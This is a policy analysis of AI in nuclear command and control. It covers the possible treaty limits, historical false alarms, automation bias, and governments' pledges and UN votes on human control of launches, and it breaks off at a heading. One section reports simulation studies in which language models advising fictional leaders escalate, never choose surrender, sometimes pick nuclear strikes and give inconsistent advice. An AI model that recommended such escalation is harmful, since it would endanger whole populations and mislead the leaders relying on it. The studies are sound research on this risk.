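Launch procedures differ between countries and are partly secret, and the American ones are the best known. Satellites with infrared sensors would detect an attack first, usually within a minute or so, by the heat of the rocket exhaust. Ground radars would detect the missiles several minutes later, once they had risen above the horizon. Computers already filter these signals and predict where the missiles will land. Officers then compare the sensor readings, look for faults and decide how confident to be in the warning.

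If the attack seems real, officers brief the leader and present options, most of which planners wrote long before. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15. Once the officers have assessed the warning and reached the leader, perhaps ten minutes remain. In the United States, the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

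The president then reads out a code to prove who is speaking. The command centre sends a short encrypted order, which machines route over several radio and satellite links. Crew members check the order against codes in their own safes before turning the keys to launch.

Targeting mostly happens before any crisis. Planners choose the targets, and computers calculate and store the trajectories. After launch, the guidance computer steers the missile, and nobody can call it back.

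AI is already used in this chain, though outsiders can't tell how extensively. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, and mentioned the analysis of large streams of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). The Pentagon also plans to connect NC3 to a network that links sensors and forces across all the armed services. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI is central to the part of that plan for interpreting incoming information.

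### Four possible limits

The Rome sentence sets the narrowest limit, under which no machine may make the final decision. AI could still detect an attack, assess it and recommend a single response. Because the order would still come from a person, a state could even replace its missile crews with software, which would remove the crews' chance to refuse.

A wider limit covers the work around the decision. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) traces its wording to a 2022 paper in which three nuclear-armed states promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Under this wording, a person must control each critical action and take part in it, but machines may help as much as the state likes. States can therefore keep using computers to process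 radar signals, which they need to run a warning system. The wording doesn't define "critical", so it may not cover a weather forecast for the missile's route, though it must surely cover a missile warning.

The third possibility is to have no AI anywhere in NC3. This would still allow older software that doesn't use AI, however dangerous, so it is less strict than it sounds. Few people call for a complete ban. Chaudhry and Klein (2023) come close in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, where they argue that the United States should prohibit or very tightly constrain AI in the riskiest military decisions. A complete ban would also have to define where NC3 ends. When a conventional command network that relies heavily on AI feeds information into the nuclear one, negotiators must either extend the ban to that network or accept a large gap.

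Finally, the Rome participants want a treaty against "reckless" integration. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Under that meaning, a state that had thoroughly tested its AI warning system would comply, while one that had skipped the tests might not. The limit would then depend on how carefully a state adopts AI, and it could apply to any step of a launch or to none. The participants' stated purpose is "meaningful human control", so AI that left people no real chance to refuse would presumably be reckless. Without agreed tests for recklessness, each state would decide for itself whether it complied.

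The table shows which steps the other three limits would cover. "Covered" in the human-control column means a person must be in charge, though AI may still help. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) lists several of the possible uses, including signal processing, combining data from many sensors and watching networks for intruders.

| Step | What machine learning could add | No machine makes the final decision | Human control of all critical actions | No AI in NC3 |
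|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finding weak signals, combining sensors | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Assessment | A probability that the attack is real | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Advice | Summaries, new options, forecasts of the enemy's response | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Decision | The order itself | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Authentication | Detecting a forged voice or message | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
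| Transmission | Routing around damaged links, spotting intruders | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Targeting | New targets chosen during a war | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Flight | Evading defences, finding a target that has moved | Not covered | Arguable | Usually outside NC3 |

### Perimeter and orders given in advance

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand by Western writers, to guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, the leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as shaking, flashes and radiation, while other equipment checked whether the links to the high command still worked. If bombs had gone off and the links had failed, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly across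 the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

Soviet designers considered a version without the crew and, by most accounts, rejected it. With the crew, Perimeter probably complies with a ban on machines making the final decision. But if the crew's orders are to launch whenever the equipment shows that the conditions are met, a script that always answered yes could replace them. Accounts differ on whether the crew has real discretion. A ban on AI would not cover Perimeter, because its 1980s electronics did no machine learning, so the term "automated system" is better here.

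Leaders can also give an order in advance without any such machinery. Each British prime minister writes a letter of instructions to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open it only if they judge that an attack has destroyed the government.

A leader who ordered a computer to launch if it found that the leadership was dead would have chosen a rule, but the launch would depend on the computer's finding. If the finding was wrong, nobody would have decided to launch in the situation that actually existed. The argument that the leader made the decision in advance and the machine merely carried it out is therefore weak. Requiring human control of all critical actions would rule out this arrangement, whereas the Rome sentence could be read as either allowing or prohibiting it. A treaty could settle the matter by requiring a living person to confirm the order after the event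 that triggers it.

A serious argument for such systems, which helped to justify Perimeter, is that a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But this works only if the leader trusts the system, and a system that can retaliate after the government has been destroyed could also launch by mistake while the government is intact.

### An AI warning and ten minutes to decide

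If an AI system reports an attack and the leader has ten minutes to decide whether to launch, the Rome sentence is satisfied because the leader makes the final decision. Two Cold War false alarms suggest what else would have to go right to avoid a mistaken launch.

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

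On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he couldn't be certain. He later explained that he expected a first strike to involve far more than five missiles and didn't fully trust the new system. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

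The officers in 1979 had a source of information besides the alarm, and Petrov had his own idea of what an attack ought to look like. A leader who sees only the AI system's conclusion would have neither to check it against.

#### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the system never misses an attack, the chance that an alarm is right is

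*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If the chance of an attack on a given day (*p*) is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm on a peaceful day (*f*) is one in 10,000, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. A million days would bring one attack and about 100 false alarms, roughly one every 27 years. An officer who knew only that the system was right on 99.99% of peaceful days might easily conclude that the alarm was almost certainly real.

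Making the system ten times more reliable raises the chance that an alarm is real to only 9%. If a second sensor also has a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 and fails independently, an alarm from both sensors is right 99% of the time. AI that merges all the sensor data into a single assessment could remove this advantage, because one fault in the merging software would corrupt everything the leader sees. The exercise data of 1979 had a similar effect when it appeared in several command centres at once.

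The result also depends heavily on *p*, how likely an attack was before the alarm went off, which nobody knows. If *p* rises to one in 1,000 during a severe crisis, an alarm from the original single sensor is right 91% of the time. Somebody has to estimate *p*, and that takes political judgment as much as technical judgment.

#### Automation bias

A person who could reject an AI system's warning of a launch may still accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Chaudhry and Klein think people would be unlikely to contradict such a warning, whether or not it was right.

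Experimental results are more mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the 9,000-person, nine-country experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

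In the easier rounds, the public sample followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9% of trials. Cadets changed their answers only a little more than half as often as the public. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The description had little effect on the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference between the groups. But the cadets also did much better in practice, with 77% correct against the public's 52%, so they had less reason to take advice. Students sorting pictures of aircraft are also in a very different situation from a head of state woken to decide on a nuclear launch.

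More accurate machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, in which people made more errors of this kind when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People would find it very hard to doubt a warning system that had given no alarms for 20 years, even though its first alarm would probably be false.

People can also wrongly override a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew overrode it under stress. Leaving the last step to a human therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision. With nuclear weapons, though, acting on a false warning is harder to correct than dismissing a real one. A state that dismisses a real warning can still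 retaliate later with whatever survives, usually including submarines at sea, but it can't take back missiles fired in response to a false one. This is a good reason to give people the power to stop a launch, though it doesn't mean they will use it.

Kimball and the Future of Life Institute both want warning software kept physically disconnected from the launch command, so a software fault couldn't start a war by itself. Because a fault could still mislead the person who decides whether to launch, the Institute also wants a second source of information wherever AI helps to detect threats.

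### A language model that drafts the options

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could write the list of responses that a leader sees. The Rome sentence would allow this too. But the leader can't choose an option that isn't on the list, and under time pressure is more likely to choose the first or best-described one. Kimball warns about lists written by algorithms, and doesn't want AI software to select nuclear targets before or during a war.

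Several research groups have tested what language models tend to suggest in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early example, had eight copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The study tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each.

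None of the five models, all now obsolete, reduced tensions to a statistically significant degree over the two weeks, and some runs escalated by more than 50% in a single turn without a clear cause. Nuclear strikes were rare. In the scenario without an initial attack, they made up about 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training for safety and obedience chose them about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and warned that the results could depend on the wording of their instructions.

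*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

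At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons for the battlefield) in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the games' accident rule raised a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to the maximum.

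The rules rewarded escalation. A side won by gaining territory, and on each turn the side that had acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap. A model trying to win had reasons to escalate that a real leader, with cities to lose, would not have. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. The sample of 21 games is also too small for precise percentages.

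A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), produced far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to pick from a fixed list of responses. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose an actual strike in under 2%.

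Part of the difference between Payne's games and the benchmark comes from repetition. A game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, the highest rate for any model in the benchmark, about 45% of games would include at least one. The rules and the story probably explain the rest of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a nuclear strike in the benchmark. A government that tested a model in only one of these settings could badly misjudge it.

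Inconsistent advice may be as worrying as aggressive advice. When models were asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference could reflect real doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only the language of the instructions changed. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

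The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether officers would be more cautious or consistent than the models. Its fixed lists of options also left out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Still, two aides who put the same question to the same model could give the leader quite different advice without knowing it. Human control of this step would at least require people to draw up their own options before reading the machine's.

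### AI in conventional forces

AI can affect a nuclear decision without being part of the launch system. Some states keep missiles on moving trucks so that an enemy can't find them all. Su and colleagues warn that AI could make it easier to track these launchers and guide conventional missiles to them. If an attacker can destroy 90% of 100 launchers, ten survive to retaliate, but if it can destroy 99%, only one does. A state that expects to lose its missiles this way has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, or to build many more.

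The Future of Life Institute thinks this mainly concerns China, because the other major powers rely more on submarines. Chaudhry and Klein include Russia's mobile launchers and add that the tracking matters even if it doesn't work, as long as the launchers' owner believes it does.

None of the four limits would cover this case, because the AI belongs to the opponent's conventional forces. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly separately calls for preventing the malicious use of AI in cyberattacks on nuclear infrastructure, but that wouldn't apply to a missile strike. The table gives the results for all five cases.

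| Case | No machine makes the final decision | Human control of all critical actions | No AI in NC3 | No "reckless" integration of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with its crew | Allowed | Depends on the crew's freedom to refuse | Allowed, as it isn't AI | Allowed, as it isn't AI |
| Advance order that a computer triggers | Disputed | Forbidden | Forbidden only if the computer uses AI | Probably forbidden if the computer uses AI |
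| AI warning with ten minutes to decide | Allowed | Allowed if people can check the warning | Forbidden | Depends on testing and safeguards |
| Language model that drafts the options | Allowed | Allowed if people control the list | Forbidden | Depends on testing and safeguards |
| Conventional AI that tracks missile launchers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### The case for some AI in NC3

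A complete ban would also rule out uses of AI that might make war less likely. The Future of Life Institute, though wary of AI, accepts that it could detect threats more accurately and that faster analysis could leave people more time to think. If software takes one minute to assess a warning that would take analysts four, the leader has 13 minutes instead of ten. Better software might also have recognised that the Soviet missile warning in 1983 was a false alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

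The usual objection to the claim that AI would improve accuracy is that AI learns from examples, and there are hardly any. Chaudhry and Klein point out that nuclear weapons have been used only twice, in a very different world. This is less of a problem for detection, because sensors have recorded many missile tests and space launches, and AI could learn from that data what a rocket looks like. There are no comparable examples of a real nuclear attack or of a leader's best response to one. The case for AI is therefore much stronger for detection than for assessment or advice. Even in detection, the dangerous errors are likely to be new ones. The engineers of 1983 hadn't prepared their software for the angle of sunlight that caused the false alarm, and a model not trained on it might have failed in the same way.

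The time argument has a different weakness. As the Future of Life Institute notes, if both sides use AI to act faster, neither gains an advantage, and both may have to leave more to machines. A military could also use the three minutes to respond faster, without giving the leader any more time. States would gain hours or days without any AI if they stopped planning to launch on warning of an attack.

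A compromise would be to use AI to check warnings but never to issue them. The software would look for known causes of error, such as clouds, faulty chips and stray exercise data, and show the officers what it had found. If it failed, the officers would be no worse off than they are now, unless it led them to dismiss a real warning. That mistake would be much less serious than launching at a false alarm for a state whose submarines could still retaliate.

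## What governments have pledged about AI and nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. All five have stated in some form that people control the use of their nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. These four have said much less about this.

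Governments have variously promised human "control", "oversight" or only "involvement". They have also applied those words to different things, such as the final decision, the steps before and after it, or NC3 as a whole. A state could therefore keep one of these promises while breaking another.

### The 2022 wording

In a working paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, France, Britain and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. This is still the widest promise by any nuclear-armed state. "Informing" covers warning and advice, and "executing" covers the crews who carry out the order. The three governments described this as long-standing policy, so they were not offering to change anything, and they proposed no way to verify it.

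National documents from the same year made similar but not identical pledges. The US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Stopping matters because a machine that kept firing after the president wanted to end a war would be as dangerous as one that started it. Britain's defence ministry promised "human political control" of its weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That pledge would allow extensive use of AI in those systems.

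In February 2023 the US State Department tried to get more countries to accept the 2022 sentence by putting it, almost word for word, into a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The version that governments began to endorse that November has no nuclear clause, and the document doesn't explain the change. The most likely reason is that the US wanted many endorsers, and most candidates had no nuclear weapons and no say over anyone's launch procedures. Removing the clause also kept arguments about nuclear disarmament out of a text mainly about conventional forces.

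The deletion didn't cancel the 2022 promise, which is in a separate document. But the two versions of the declaration have nearly the same title, so people can easily quote the first one as if more than 50 governments had signed it. A state that endorsed only the final version has made no pledge about nuclear launches.

Congress added a domestic rule in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. A later president can't drop a statute as quietly as a declaration. But the act uses the word "should" and sets no penalty, and none of these three safeguards clearly covers an AI system that misreads a radar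 signal or recommends a strike.

### What China accepted and what it didn't

The 2022 sentence reappeared in September 2024 at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in Seoul. About 60 countries endorsed its "Blueprint for Action", which calls for human control and involvement in the actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear weapons. Most of these countries have no nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by endorsing it. China attended but did not endorse the document.

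On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments did not sign a joint text, but each published this statement in its own official account of the meeting.

The Lima formula does not mention informing or executing the decision. China may have objected to those words in Seoul because a promise about warning and advice would invite questions about systems that Beijing keeps secret. It may also have disliked the forum, where the United States and its allies played a large part. If the problem was the forum, China might accept the longer Seoul wording in a private negotiation with Washington. Lima may be as far as China will go for now if it objected to the wording itself.

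Support for the REAIM summits then weakened. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes in its 2026 yearbook that the organisers postponed the third summit. It took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and only about 35 of the 85 countries present signed its document. China did not sign, and neither did the United States, which had previously promoted such texts.

### The General Assembly resolution

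Mexico brought the subject to the United Nations in the autumn of 2025. The General Assembly adopted its resolution, number 80/23, on 1 December. The operative text, in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four paragraphs:

1. The Assembly "demands" that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, human control and oversight continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".
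2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies which affirm this and which state that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".
3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament forums.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in 2026.

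"Demands" is a strong verb for a body that can only recommend. The word "including" matters more because it extends the first paragraph to systems that don't use AI, such as the Soviet system Perimeter.

The first paragraph therefore covers more than the 2022 sentence, though it may require less human involvement at each step. For example, an officer who watches an automatic warning system and could switch it off is overseeing it, but arguably isn't taking part in each critical action, as the 2022 sentence requires. How much this difference matters depends on what "control" adds to "oversight", and the Assembly defined neither term.

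The second paragraph refers to "nuclear-weapon States", which in NPT language means only the five that the treaty recognises. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could therefore argue that it does not urge them to publish anything. The five recognised states would inform other countries voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", and each government would decide for itself when that exception applies.

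In the preamble, the Assembly also credits the longer 2022 wording to France and Britain alone, though the United States co-wrote it. It credits the United States, along with China, only with the Lima formula. The drafters may have been quoting more recent statements, but anyone relying on the resolution would think that the United States had accepted only the narrower promise.

#### The vote

All nine nuclear-armed states declined to support the UN General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8 in favour, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The full Assembly then voted 118 to 9 in favour, again with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

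A second AI resolution in the same session, on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, so the subject of AI in warfare was evidently not why other governments withheld support from the nuclear text. Bjertén and Varella point out that some of those governments rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the reasons that governments gave:

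- France, Britain and the United States could not support a text that ignored the potential benefits of AI for NC3. China's reasoning was similar, though it abstained.
- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- Pakistan complained that the resolution dealt only with NC3 and left out other risks where AI and nuclear weapons meet. It also thought the text overlooked how differently states run these systems and how much they disclose.

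None of these governments argued that a machine should be able to launch nuclear weapons. The Western complaint is accurate, because the only benefits the preamble mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification. But a state can believe that AI improves early warning and still accept human control over it, as the three had promised to do in 2022. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to keep others from setting a norm, since even a non-binding resolution can create expectations. That explanation fits the facts better than the stated reason, because France and Britain voted against a demand close to their own published policy.

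Pakistan's objection about scope is more substantial, because the resolution does nothing about conventional AI that tracks missile launchers.

The United States also objected to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime for AI when it explained its vote against the general resolution, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). It had supported an earlier version of the resolution in 2024. The objection suggests that the Trump administration would be unreceptive to any UN process on AI and nuclear weapons.

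The general resolution led to an informal exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. The agenda item for the nuclear resolution lets delegates return to the subject in 2026, but it does not guarantee that anyone will propose a stronger text or change a vote.

### The NPT review conference of 2026

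The next opportunity came at the NPT review conference in New York, from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Russia had just published a national report with a sentence on the subject. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), from the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, quotes Russia as saying that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including "strict control" by its highest leaders. Russia calls this approach "an absolute constant" and adds that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter's author had not seen Russia make such a statement before and hoped it might be a point of agreement at the conference.

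Early drafts of the conference's outcome document did include human control, and the third, Rev. 2, called for its "full and effective maintenance at all times" (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement supported some version of this, and Cambodia emphasised that states cannot delegate the decision to an automated system. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, several delegations thought the first draft did too little about AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

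*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the reference as unnecessary and that the conference president removed it. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) states that only Russia opposed the language on AI. NPT review conferences adopt their documents by consensus, so one country can block a text. The next draft, on 21 May, mentioned only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". It thus included the word "benefits", which the Western powers had found lacking in the UN resolution.

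Even after the clause on human control was dropped, the conference ended without an outcome document, the third in a row to do so. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final breakdown to divisions over Iran, so the clause would have failed with the rest of the document even if Russia had accepted it. An agreed document would have applied to at most five of the nine nuclear-armed states, because the other four are outside the treaty or claim to be.

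Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to leave the question of human responsibility for nuclear use open so that they can bargain with it. The evidence for this is thin, because they name only Russia as an objector, and France, Britain and the United States had already made that commitment in 2022 without getting anything in return. However, none of the three made a clause on human responsibility a condition of agreement. The American delegate told the closing session that the United States had been ready to join the last draft, which didn't contain the clause.

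Russia's behaviour is less contradictory than it looks, because a government can describe human control as its settled practice without accepting an obligation to other states to maintain it. Calling a promise "unnecessary" is consistent with that position. Russia's wording is also vague. "Decisive" suggests that a person makes the final decision, but "the field of nuclear weapons" could cover everything from radar to missile crews, or nothing in particular. The statement that the president decides doesn't fit easily with the role of Perimeter's bunker crew, if that system still works as most accounts describe.

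### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India's 2003 nuclear doctrine gives a political council under the prime minister the power to authorise a nuclear strike. This implies that a machine can't make the decision, but the doctrine predates current concern about AI and doesn't deal with warning or advice. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the UN resolution as a cautious step towards lower risk, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

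Pakistan appears to have endorsed the Seoul blueprint in 2024. If so, it has accepted broader wording than China has. It still abstained on the resolution a year later, for the reasons above.

Israel's oldest nuclear policy is to neither confirm nor deny that it has nuclear weapons. It can't easily publish a policy on who controls them without giving that up. It voted against both 2025 resolutions on AI.

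North Korea also voted against both. Its statute of September 2022 gives the country's leader all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. It also provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. A computer could launch the missiles, but given North Korea's technology, officers with standing orders seem more likely to do it. Either way, such an advance order removes most of the human judgement that the other pledges are meant to protect.

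### Shenzhen, November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. Reuters reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Bessent referred to AI as "SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for it.

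He described the agreement in three ways within one interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without "a human being involved".

The first of these rules covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first rule, but perhaps not the second or third. The third would require a person to take part in launching an operation, but AI might run it from then on.

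Bessent didn't mention nuclear weapons, but the agreement would cover launching them, which is a major military action by any reasonable reading. It is broader than the Lima formula, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a launch without having "control" over it. An officer who relays a machine's launch order and has no power to refuse is involved, but that arrangement would clearly violate the Lima wording.

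The larger difference is that in 2024 each government published the same sentence, while the Reuters report on Shenzhen mentions no joint text and quotes no Chinese official about the agreement. Trump was vaguer than his Treasury secretary, saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Even from an official as senior as the Treasury secretary, a spoken paraphrase is a poor basis for holding either country to anything, particularly when it changes from sentence to sentence, as his did.

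The account still deserves some weight. Biden made the Lima commitment, and Trump has reversed many of Biden's policies, including US support for the UN resolution on military AI. But Bessent counted the Shenzhen agreement among the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it, which suggests that the administration accepts the general principle, at least as one to share with China. The two governments had also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, where officials could put the principle in writing. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

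#### The three-power declaration

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day, and the three issued a "Declaration toward Peace". The passages quoted in Croucher's (2026) clause-by-clause review, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, but not AI. The leaders repeated an older formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

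That dialogue has no date or agenda. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the wording on nuclear war positive but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy".

The dialogue could still be useful for addressing AI. Russia said it opposed the UN resolution because the nuclear-weapon states should talk first, and three of those five states are now promising to talk about nuclear risks. If the Americans or the Chinese put AI on the agenda, Russia would have trouble calling the discussion premature. All three governments have already made some statement about human control, which would give them a modest text to start from.

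Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control over them. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that had ratified the nuclear ban treaty called for such control at the end of a conference at the UN, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend.

### The wordings compared

Two hypothetical arrangements show the differences. In the first, software alone assesses whether an attack is under way and reports the result to the leader, who then decides whether to launch. In the second, the leader decides after proper human advice, and software alone fires the missiles, with no crew who could refuse.

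| Wording | Software alone judges the warning | Software alone carries out the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 working paper and Seoul blueprint | Violation | Violation |
| US defence act for 2025 | Not clearly covered | Violation |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Violation, unless people control and oversee the software | Violation, unless people control and oversee the software |
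| Russia's 2026 report | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Allowed | Allowed |

The United States and China share only the two wordings that allow both arrangements. The Lima wording excludes the case people fear most, in which a machine starts a nuclear war without any human decision. But the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 began with faulty information, and only the broader wordings would require anyone to check such information.

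The last table lists the widest scope of human control each nuclear-armed state has accepted. Most entries are policy statements that a government could revise without breaking a treaty. The American entry dates from the Biden administration, though the defence act puts part of it into law.

| State | Widest scope of human control accepted | Source of the commitment | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
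| United States | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision; with China, only the decision itself | 2022 working paper; Lima, 2024 | Against |
| France | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision | 2022 working paper | Against |
| Britain | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision | 2022 working paper | Against |
| China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Lima, 2024 | Abstained |
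| Russia | "Decisive" human involvement, with no defined scope | National report, 2026 | Against |
| Pakistan | Apparently all actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Abstained |
| India | The decision, by implication | Nuclear doctrine, 2003 | Abstained |
| Israel | No public policy, as it doesn't acknowledge having the weapons | None | Against |
| North Korea | The leader's decision, except that a strike is automatic if an attack endangers the command system | Law of 2022 | Against |

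## How a pledge of human control over launch could be checked

All five recognised nuclear-weapon states have promised some form of human control over launch, but none has offered other countries a way to check. As of July 2026 they weren't discussing how to enforce the principle either, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Herbert Lin of Stanford University calls any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025).

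Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, and called the lack of oversight a fragile political choice. Governments could pledge human control over launch without oversight too, but each would then have to decide how far to believe its rivals.

### Why inspectors would have trouble

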